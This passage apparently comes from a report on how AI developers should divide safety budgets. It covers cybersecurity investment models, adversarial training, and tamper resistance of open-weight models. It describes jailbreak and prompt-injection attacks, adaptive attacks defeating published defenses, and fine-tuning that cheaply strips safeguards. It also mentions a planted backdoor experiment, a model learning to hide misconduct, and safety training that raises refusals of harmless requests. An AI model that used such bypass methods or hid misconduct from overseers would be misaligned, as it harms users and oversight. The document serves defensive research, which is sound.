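If the losses and the budget in the example were both in millions of dollars, the developer should spend $32.2 million on the first route (32% of its loss), $13.9 million on the second (35%) and nothing on the third. A budget of $100 million would be more than twice the $46.1 million total that the losses justify.

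Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for two families of curves, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz+1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For the first family with β = 1, the firm should never spend more than 25%. Lelarge extended the 37% limit to every curve that never rises with spending and is log-convex. Log-convexity means roughly that each dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did.

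The proof is short. Write r(z) for the expected loss that remains after spending z, so that r(0) = vL, and r* for the value at the best spending z*. There the slope of r is −1, so the slope of ln r is −1/r*. A convex curve never dips below its tangent, so following the tangent back to zero spending gives

ln(vL) ≥ ln r* + z*/r*

With y = z*/r*, this rearranges to z*/(vL) ≤ y·exp(−y), and y·exp(−y) is never larger than 1/e.

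### High risk doesn't always justify high spending

In Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, extremely vulnerable information costs so much to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, investment pays only when the vulnerability v is between about 10% and 70%. Their example is a company trying to sell a business unit, where so many people may know about the plan that watching them all would cost more than the secret is worth. Tamper resistance for published weights would be a similar case if attackers could cheaply undo every defense the developer could afford.

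In Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a hypothetical appliance maker allocates money in steps of $1 million, checking each time whether the step would prevent at least that much expected loss. Two of its databases are worth $100 million each. One has an 80% chance of a breach and the other 20%, so their expected losses are $80 million and $20 million. Yet the company spends $3 million on the database with the 80% risk and $4 million on the one with the 20% risk.

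This happens because spending is assumed to reduce expected loss faster on the most vulnerable database. The first million cuts that database's expected loss from $80 million to $10 million, and the third leaves $1.25 million. A fourth would save only about $0.6 million. On the other database, the fourth million saves exactly $1 million, so the firm breaks even on it, and it is counted as spent in the example.

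Assuming different productivity curves could completely change the firm's allocation, even if its estimates of the losses and breach probabilities stayed the same. An AI developer likewise can't divide its budget using only a list of its largest risks, because it also needs to know how quickly spending reduces each of them.

### Why 37% isn't a general ceiling

Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm already has some security in place and can add to it without new fixed costs. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) likewise defines z as spending beyond the existing baseline. If investing is still worthwhile, a fixed cost F raises the best total spending, as a share of the expected loss vL, by F/(vL). The assumption of no new fixed costs may nearly hold for a developer that already runs a monitor, but it doesn't hold for one that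 has to build its first.

The shape of the curve matters even without fixed costs. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, examined threats that enough money can eliminate. In the counterexample, the probability of a breach is

v × (1 − z/b)^k

until spending reaches b, after which it is zero. The largest share of expected loss worth spending is then ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1). That is 44% for k = 3 and approaches 50% as k falls to 2. Willemson also explained how to adjust the curve so that it satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions without changing the answer.

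If the second derivative need not be continuous, k can fall below 2. The share rises to 79% for k = 1.1 and approaches 100% as k nears 1. Near that limit, risk falls to zero in almost a straight line. Each dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did, so the curve isn't log-convex and Lelarge's proof doesn't apply. The outdated software component that Microsoft's red team found is a plausible real example, because half an update may achieve little and a complete one removes the flaw.

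Krutilla and colleagues review further work on S-shaped, linear and other curves. With some of these, the best investment jumps suddenly as vulnerability rises and can exceed 37% of the expected loss. They describe log-convexity as necessary for the 37% limit, but Lelarge proved only that it is sufficient. The best investment can still stay below 37% when a curve has one small departure from log-convexity. They also cite a review concluding that the curve's true shape is an empirical question.

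The limit can also fail when attackers respond to the defense. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing a rational attacker may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and that small changes in vulnerability can switch the best choice from "all in" to "none".

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, because a firm would no longer treat a small chance of ruin as equivalent to the expected loss. They also did not model a single investment that protects several assets with correlated risks. Their model therefore leaves out much of what an AI developer buys with its safety budget, such as biological weapons safeguards and monitors that cover several threat routes. A developer shouldn't use 37% as a ceiling unless it has evidence about how its own risks fall as spending rises.

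### Measures that last

The original model covers a single period, as if security assets lost all their value by the end of it. Krutilla and colleagues built a version in which the assets lose a fraction δ of their value each year and the firm requires a return of r on its money. At the best level of investment, the last dollar's worth of assets prevents r + δ dollars of loss a year. The two models give the same amount of security assets only when r + δ = 1.

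In a safety budget, this changes the cost side of the equal-return rule. Suppose a collection of attacks loses 40% of its usefulness each year as attackers move on, and the developer requires a 10% return. A dollar invested in the collection then costs 50 cents a year, while a dollar spent on inference for a monitor is used up when the monitor runs. The developer should therefore require half as much annual return from the last dollar spent on the collection as from the last dollar spent on monitoring. This advantage would disappear if attackers made the whole collection obsolete within a year.

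### When outsiders bear the loss

A firm that uses the Gordon–Loeb model counts only its own losses, but an attack on it can hurt many other people. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that such spillovers can make it rational for companies to invest less in security than is best for society. In Lelarge's model of a network, strategic users always invest too little, because each one's protection also lowers the risk to everyone else.

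Krutilla and colleagues describe an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that includes these outside losses, so the 37% limit applies to the combined loss. Once the harm to outsiders is at least 172% of the firm's own expected loss, the limit is more than the firm itself expects to lose, and a firm that considers only its own losses has no reason to spend that much.

For the first route in the example, an expected loss of $100 million justifies spending $32.2 million. If the developer bears only a tenth of that loss, its first dollar of spending saves it just 50 cents, so a developer concerned only with its own costs spends nothing.

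Fixing the size of the budget solves only part of this problem. The best split wouldn't change if the developer bore the same fraction of the loss on every route, because all its private returns would shrink by the same factor. But the fractions probably differ. Planted instructions harm the developer's customers, who can take their business elsewhere, while a biological attack would mostly harm people who had never used the product.

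Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the loss on the first route and all of it on the other two. With a fixed budget of 100, it minimizes its own losses by spending 31.3, 36.4 and 32.3 on the three routes, in that order. The total loss, including what falls on outsiders, is then 27.2. If the developer ignored the risks and split the budget equally, the total loss would be lower, at 25.4.

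## The cost and return of adversarial data

To apply the equal-return rule, a developer has to know how fast each measure lowers risk as spending on it grows. Researchers have measured parts of this relationship for adversarial data, mostly on small models. Their usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result.

### How adversarial training works

In each round of adversarial training, engineers attack the current model, keep the attacks that succeed, mix them with ordinary examples and train the model on the mixture. The ordinary examples help the model keep its other abilities and stop it from treating everything as an attack. Each later round needs new attacks because the model has learned to resist many of the old ones. Developers can train classifiers on synthetic attacks in a similar way.

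Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran this loop on models of many sizes. They mainly trained classifiers for simple tasks, such as detecting spam emails. They built these from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion).

In each round they attacked 200 examples and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest clean. They kept failed attacks in the pool but sampled recent and successful ones more often. As the model improved, weak attacks stopped working, so they raised the number of search steps per attack from 8 at the start to 64 at the end.

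### Most of the compute goes into finding attacks

Adversarial training uses compute both to search for attacks and to train the model. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token and about 6N to train on it. Howe and colleagues' main attack is gradient-based, meaning it uses the model's internal calculations to improve a short string added to the text. Each search step takes one gradient calculation (6N per token) and tries 128 candidate changes (2N per token each), for a total of 262N per token. That is about 44 times the compute needed to train on the same text once.

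Multiplying this by the number of examples gives a rough estimate of the compute needed per round. The search uses about 70 times as much compute as the training with 8 search steps per attack, and about 560 times as much with 64 steps. Engineers can reduce the search compute considerably by storing the calculations for the part of the text that doesn't change, but the search would still use most of the compute.

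A developer that wants to spend less on adversarial data should therefore look for a less expensive way to find attacks. Halving the number of training examples would save almost nothing if the search stayed the same. Howe and colleagues point out that methods which directly alter the model's internal activity find adversarial examples with less compute than their own gradient-based search.

### How returns change with scale

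The first rounds bring the largest gains. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary data usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and so did the training overall. Size alone didn't reliably improve robustness. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters and no safety training was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

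The protection also depended on how closely a new attack resembled the ones in training. Models trained against the gradient-based attack resisted a weaker search-based attack. When Howe and colleagues moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones often lost much of it. When they moved the string to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

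Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the attacker's. If the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, a developer would have to quadruple its training compute to double the compute needed for an attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

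This comparison is between growth rates, not total costs. The developer pays for a training run once, while the measured attack cost is for a single input. If the developer faces thousands of separate attackers, one run raises the cost for all of them, so the training can be worthwhile even when attackers gain from each doubling. The training is worth less if one attacker can find a working attack and share it.

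### Canale's scaling law for safety work

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring how the effort of keeping a model safe grows with the model. For each risk, the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target is

effort = a × N^α

where N is the model's size or another measure of its ability, a sets the starting cost, and α sets how quickly the cost grows. The effort can be compute, training examples or some other resource. Both a and α belong to a particular risk, training method and test, so a better method can change them.

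Canale applied this to the data that Howe and colleagues had published, using Pythia spam classifiers of eight sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on ordinary emails within two points of its starting value. The compute needed to reach the target, including the search for attacks, grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute.

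That is good news if the budget grows fast enough. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so the compute for pretraining (the original training) grew in proportion to N. The defense's share of that compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which Canale classifies as "scaling helps". If a developer increases its training text in proportion to model size, pretraining compute grows as N², and the share falls even faster.

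A fixed safety budget doesn't grow with model size, so its scaling exponent is zero. Suppose a developer spends 15 of its 100 units on adversarial training. If it builds a model ten times larger and the N^0.60 trend holds, it needs 60 units to reach the same target. It would have to take 45 units from other measures or accept more successful attacks, even though adversarial training now uses less compute relative to pretraining.

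### Why the fastest-growing risk comes to dominate

When a developer has to correct several risks, the one whose cost grows with the largest exponent eventually accounts for most of the total, even if it is cheap at first. In a hypothetical case where the cost of resisting jailbreaks grows as N^0.5 and the cost of resisting planted instructions grows as N^1.2, planted instructions would eventually account for most of the cost.

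| Model size | Jailbreaks | Planted instructions | Planted instructions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 251 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3,981 | 93% |

The total cost grows as about N^0.64 between the two smallest models and as N^1.09 between the two largest, so measuring only the smallest would underestimate the growth. Canale proves that this happens whenever the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents. A developer should therefore estimate each risk separately, because an average from small models can hide the risk that will use up the budget.

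The argument assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs of each correction, which isn't always true. Canale also trained Qwen2.5 models to correct several kinds of bad answers. Training them to avoid false answers reduced their rate of risky answers, such as those about seeking power, by an average of 16 percentage points, so the money spent on one correction covered part of another. The total also leaves out undetected risks, since a developer spends nothing on correcting them.

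### Why the exponent may not hold for frontier assistants

Canale makes no claim about frontier assistants, which can produce harmful text in many ways, whereas a spam classifier has only two possible answers. The test also used the same type of attack as the training. No model trained on a weaker attack, which added random tokens, reached the 10% target against the gradient-based attack. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

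Another problem is that the training recipe varied with model size. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and they strengthened the attack more gradually for the small ones. Canale thinks this probably exaggerated the compute needed to defend small models and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the interval for their exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether Canale is right.

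Canale's own training experiments used models closer to assistants, from the Qwen2.5 family, with up to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (exponent −0.05), while the compute needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew as N^0.48. Leaving out models below 3 billion parameters raised the exponent for risky attitudes to 0.71, which is another reason to be careful about extrapolating. The estimated exponent for sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify.

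Those three corrections don't involve attackers, but a fourth experiment is more relevant to adversarial data. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every model size tested. When they didn't, the behavior survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, so removing it at those sizes would take more than 16 times as much data. The exponents from these Qwen2.5 experiments exclude the search for failures, whereas the N^0.60 result for spam classifiers includes the search for attacks.

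### Counting the attacker's compute

Attack success rates weight all attempts equally, although one attempt may need a hundred times as much compute as another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the FLOP an attacker uses, including those used by any model that helps write the attack and by the judge that checks whether it worked. Its "cost to breach" is the average compute used per forbidden request by the time half of the requests have succeeded.

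The table compares Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. It shows the compute needed to breach each one, in trillions of FLOP, with at most ten attempts per request.

| Type of attack | Original model | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 31.3 | 44.8 |
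| Gradient-based | Half never succeeded | 189.0 |

The safety training made rewritten prompts 43% more expensive. It also made the model more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, whose success rate after ten attempts rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in natural language. They contrast these with gradient-based attacks, which produce strings that nobody would write. That explains why the training didn't help against these attacks, but not why it made them more successful.

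An attacker who can choose will use the method that needs the least compute, so the practical gain was the 16% rise in compute for templates. A modern AI chip can perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so even after that rise, the compute for one breach takes a fraction of a second, which wouldn't deter anyone. An attacker is more likely to be held back by the time and skill needed or by account bans, which FLOP counts don't measure.

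The rise in gradient-based risk matters most for a developer that publishes its weights, because the attack needs access to them. Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the risk completely. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 15% of them succeeded on a different model with 8 billion.

Protection also varied by subject. With template attacks on the safety-trained model, the cost to breach was about five times higher for harassment than for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, attackers got more harmful output per unit of compute from the safety-trained version than from the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that uneven training data is the cause, citing earlier work that found some kinds of harm get over three times as much coverage as others. If they are right, the next batch of examples would do more good on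 cybercrime than on harassment, and a developer that looked only at the average cost to breach would miss this.

Training for other purposes can undo some of the gains. In the Tulu 3 family of models, breaching a model with templates took 52.4 trillion FLOP after the first training stage, which used example answers. Two later stages, meant to improve the model's answers more generally, reduced this to 25.7 trillion. A developer may therefore have to repeat its adversarial training, or move it to the end, to keep the gains.

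### Training attacker and defender together

The attacker in the basic loop can be a fixed method or a model that learns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker model and a defender model at the same time. In each step, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request in two ways, and the defender writes two answers to each version. A third model, the judge, picks the better of two results, and the attacker and defender both learn from its choices.

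Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for getting the defender to answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They don't give the two players exactly opposite goals, because an attacker rewarded whenever the defender did badly could win by making the defender produce gibberish. The judge also rejects rewrites that change what the request means.

| Attack success rate on fixed tests | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Llama 3.1 8B before | After |
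|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |

General knowledge scores barely changed, and both models did better on a test of difficult user requests. The main drawback was that both refused more harmless requests that can look like attacks. On WildJailbreak prompts of this kind, compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama and from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen. Llama improved slightly on a different test of harmless requests, so the size of this drawback depends on what customers ask. Developers also have to check whether training makes a model harder to monitor, for example by teaching it to hide misconduct.

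Each training run used 16 Nvidia H200 chips for up to 48 hours (768 chip-hours). Half of the chips generated attacks and answers, and the rest updated the models. That total excludes the extensive tuning that Paulus and colleagues did before settling on their method. The chip time is negligible for a large developer, but these are small models, and the engineers' time may cost more.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its contribution, shows where the gains come from. With an attacker that learned only the correct output format, the Qwen defender's HarmBench rate was 5.1%, close to the 4.7% with a fully trained attacker. The difference was larger on WildJailbreak, at 16.6% against 8.5%. Having the judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing them was worse, raising the two rates to 14.1% and 30.8%. Engineering choices that take little compute can matter more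 than a stronger attacker. A red team can also reuse the trained attacker against other models.

Other researchers are trying different versions of the game. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes one player while the other learns, and mixes harmful and harmless requests in equal proportion to keep the model useful. *CHASE* (2026) also alternates between the players, but neither can see the other's internal workings. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker preliminary training so that the defender doesn't win too easily, which would leave the defender little to learn from and make further rounds mostly a waste of compute.

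### Fixed tests can overstate the return

Most tests of a defense use a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can change their methods when one fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, adjusted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

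Three of the 12 defenses relied on training against attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, trains models to ignore planted instructions. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time when they were adapted to the defense. A developer that divided its budget based on the fixed test would have paid for protection that a determined attacker could almost always get around.

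A low attack success rate on a fixed test may not be due to the defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a standard set of planted instructions succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added protection, so any defense tested on that model with those instructions would look effective. To estimate a defense's return, a developer has to compare the results of the same attacks with and without it.

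Citing earlier work on image models, Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training can give meaningful robustness if engineers develop the attacks inside the training loop, though only against the kinds of attack they use there. AdvGame does this, and part of its gain remains under adaptive testing. For the Qwen model, the success rate of one attack that rewrites prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. These gains are substantial, though smaller than a 4.7% score on fixed prompts might suggest. However, Paulus and colleagues used standard attacks with default settings, so a tailored attack might succeed more often.

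### Variety matters more than volume

Using more compute to search for training attacks with a learning attacker doesn't always help. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their attacker kept repeating variations of two successful templates. Training on its output made a small Qwen model more resistant to those templates, but the success rate of one type of attack missing from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

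They then rewarded the attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, and trained the defender to check, before each action, whether the action followed from the user's original request. With both changes, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for the two models tested were 2.9% and 3.8%. The model has to generate extra text for the check whenever it acts, so part of the cost moves from one-off training to inference and grows with use.

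The number of possible attacks also limits what a fixed budget can do. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models attackers who combine different skills. If there are S combinations and the defender has total effort c, each combination gets c/S, and attackers do better as S grows. Defenses that work across many combinations avoid some of this dilution, so checking actions against the user's request is promising.

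### Adaptive tests are expensive and incomplete

He et al. ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the model was vulnerable to them. On one model, the average worst-case attack success rate across the defenses they compared rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that difference probably comes from the harder cases, so it isn't a clean measure of how much fixed attacks overstate robustness.

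A failed adaptive attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist planted instructions, describes an attempt in which the automated attacker couldn't improve because it received no useful feedback. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A developer that pays for a weak adaptive test may learn little about its model's robustness.

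Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of compute, so their results show that the defenses can fail but not how much the defenses raised the cost of an attack. A defense that made attacks a thousand times more expensive could be well worth buying and still fail their test. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the cost but didn't use adaptive attacks. To compare adversarial data with the other four measures, a developer would need one experiment that measures, before and after training, how much a breach costs an attacker who adapts to each version of the model.

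## The cost and return of tamper resistance

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much retraining a safeguard withstands. They count the retraining in tokens of text or in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once on a small batch of examples. Ordinary safety training often fails within a few steps of retraining.

### Why retraining removes safeguards so easily

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse certain requests and leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) typically adds only a "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. An attacker therefore only needs to remove the refusals. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) notes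 that a few steps of fine-tuning or deleting some of the model's neurons can do this.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

A developer's two main remedies are to train the model against simulated tampering and to filter its pretraining data.

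### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known version of the first remedy. TAR first scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text, which hides the knowledge but doesn't stop retraining from recovering it. It then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, measures how well this worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would work less well next time. The same update includes training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities.

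They repeated this 750 times on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia A100 chips. The total was 48,000 simulated attack steps, about 100 times the 500 in their standard test attack. They also found that simulating longer attacks made the protection last longer, so a developer can get more resistance by using more compute.

The test used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while a model protected by an earlier unlearning method, RMU, averaged 64.9%.

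The main drawback was that accuracy on general questions fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Compared with a milder setting, the stronger setting of the biology version lowered the score after attacks by 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on general questions by 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%. For a developer that wants people to use its model, that loss could easily matter more than the compute.

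As with adversarial data, the protection depended on which attacks the trainers had included. An attack that fine-tuned the model on harmless biology and then on dangerous biology raised the score to 58.7% when TAR's training had left it out, but to only 29.7% when the training had included it.

### How the durability claims shrank

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues showed that much smaller changes could defeat TAR and another defense, RepNoise. In RepNoise's original test, the attack always used the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated the attack five times, some runs broke the defense. Switching fine-tuning software or slightly changing the test prompt could also overturn the results.

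Tamirisa and colleagues then found a bug that had caused their test attacks to reuse orderings from training. After they corrected it, TAR resisted the attacks consistently for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps its resistance varied with the ordering.

Results from a single run can still be misleading. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harm scores for RepNoise of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 in three runs that differed only in their random seed. A rival defense, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise scored lower (better) than BECON in the first run and higher in the other two, so a developer that paid for only one run could have chosen the wrong defense.

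Qi and colleagues suggest describing tamper resistance the way manufacturers describe safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a model would specify the attacker's methods, data and number of steps.

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark for such comparisons. They applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, because a broken model is of little use to an attacker. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74.

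TAR lowered the worst-case score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that drop. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to two other models, it had no effect on harmfulness after attacks.

Some defenses helped against weak attacks. In one test, the attacker trained the model for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. A tuned version of the Booster defense cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of the two defenses in this test left a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. A developer might use such a defense to keep honest customers from weakening a model by accident, but shouldn't rely on it against anyone trying to remove the safeguards.

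### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second remedy by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about dangerous biology. A simple text search then flagged any training document with at least two of the terms. Over 91% of pretraining documents were not flagged and needed no further checks. A small classifier could review the flagged documents, or the developer could delete them all.

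The most compute-intensive version of this process added 0.83% to the compute for training the model. The run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Around 70% of the added compute went into building the filter, which a developer can reuse. The compute for applying the filter depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so filtering would add less than 0.1% for a model ten times larger trained on the same text.

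Filtering caused no clear loss of ordinary ability. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general tests, and the filtered models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. That is over ten times as much fine-tuning as the same researchers' models resisted when protection was added after pretraining.

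That attack took 17 hours on two chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the attack's cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the compute wouldn't stop anyone, but they think an attacker may struggle to get good training data. The dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost its creators over $200,000. As with jailbreaks, sharing weakens this barrier, since only one attacker has to pay for the dataset or the retrained model.

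### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model.

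Filtering also works better on facts than on behavior. Models trained without toxic text didn't consistently resist retraining better than other models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't. Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because much of it comes from ordinary programming text.

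The reason filtered models relearn slowly is also uncertain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to transform some of a model's weights without changing its outputs. After this transformation, an unfiltered model relearned more slowly than a filtered one. The speed of relearning can therefore depend on how the weights represent the same function, as well as on what data the model was not trained on. If attackers can also transform the weights, a defense may be weaker than a standard attack suggests.

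### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. If all steps are the same size, the extra steps add about 2% to training compute.

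An attacker needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to make a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. A suppressed model of that size needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the suppressed model needed only three times as many tokens as the filtered one. It is encouraging that the advantage grew with model size, but these models are tiny by current standards, and the largest used a gentler setting than the others.

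Suppression hardly affected general text prediction. However, the 1-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse on biology questions and much worse on medical ones than it did with filtering alone. In a real application, a loss like the medical one would be the purpose of the defense, but it would also deprive honest researchers in the same field of the model's knowledge.

A more precise filter can also help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, since harmless documents often contain a few unwanted passages. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, token filtering about doubled the retraining needed at the largest model size. When tested on medical questions rather than text prediction, the token-filtered models were about as resistant as the suppressed ones by the end of a longer attack.

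| Method | Model size | Added compute | Loss of ordinary ability | Retraining withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8 billion | 48,000 simulated attack steps | 10.6 points on general questions | 500 steps, with varying results by 1,000 |
| Filtering | 6.9 billion | 0.83% of training compute | No clear loss | 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens |
| Filtering and suppression | 1 billion | About 2% more training steps, plus filtering | Little in general, more in biology | 2.09 million tokens |

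The last two rows come from different tests, so they don't show that suppression weakens a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific dangerous facts, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, which may improve quickly as the model picks up the style. Only the twentyfold gain over filtering, measured within a single experiment, is evidence about the value of adding suppression. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since one modern chip could process 2.09 million tokens for a model of that size in about a minute.

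### Testing whether a model needs protection

Before spending on tamper resistance, a developer can find out how dangerous its model would be without safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on contests that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

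The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open models matters more for deciding whether to pay for protection. If an equally capable open model exists, anyone can already use those abilities freely. A closed model like o3 doesn't allow this because its developer monitors its use.

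Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so such a test comes too late to decide whether to filter the model being tested. The developer has to rely on test results from its previous model and a forecast of how much better the next one will be. Few developers seem to have even those results. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

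### When the spending pays

The expected harm that tamper resistance prevents is

p × H × f

where p is the chance that outsiders get the weights, H is the harm the model would then add beyond what is already possible, and f is the share of that harm the protection prevents. For a developer that publishes its weights, p is 1.

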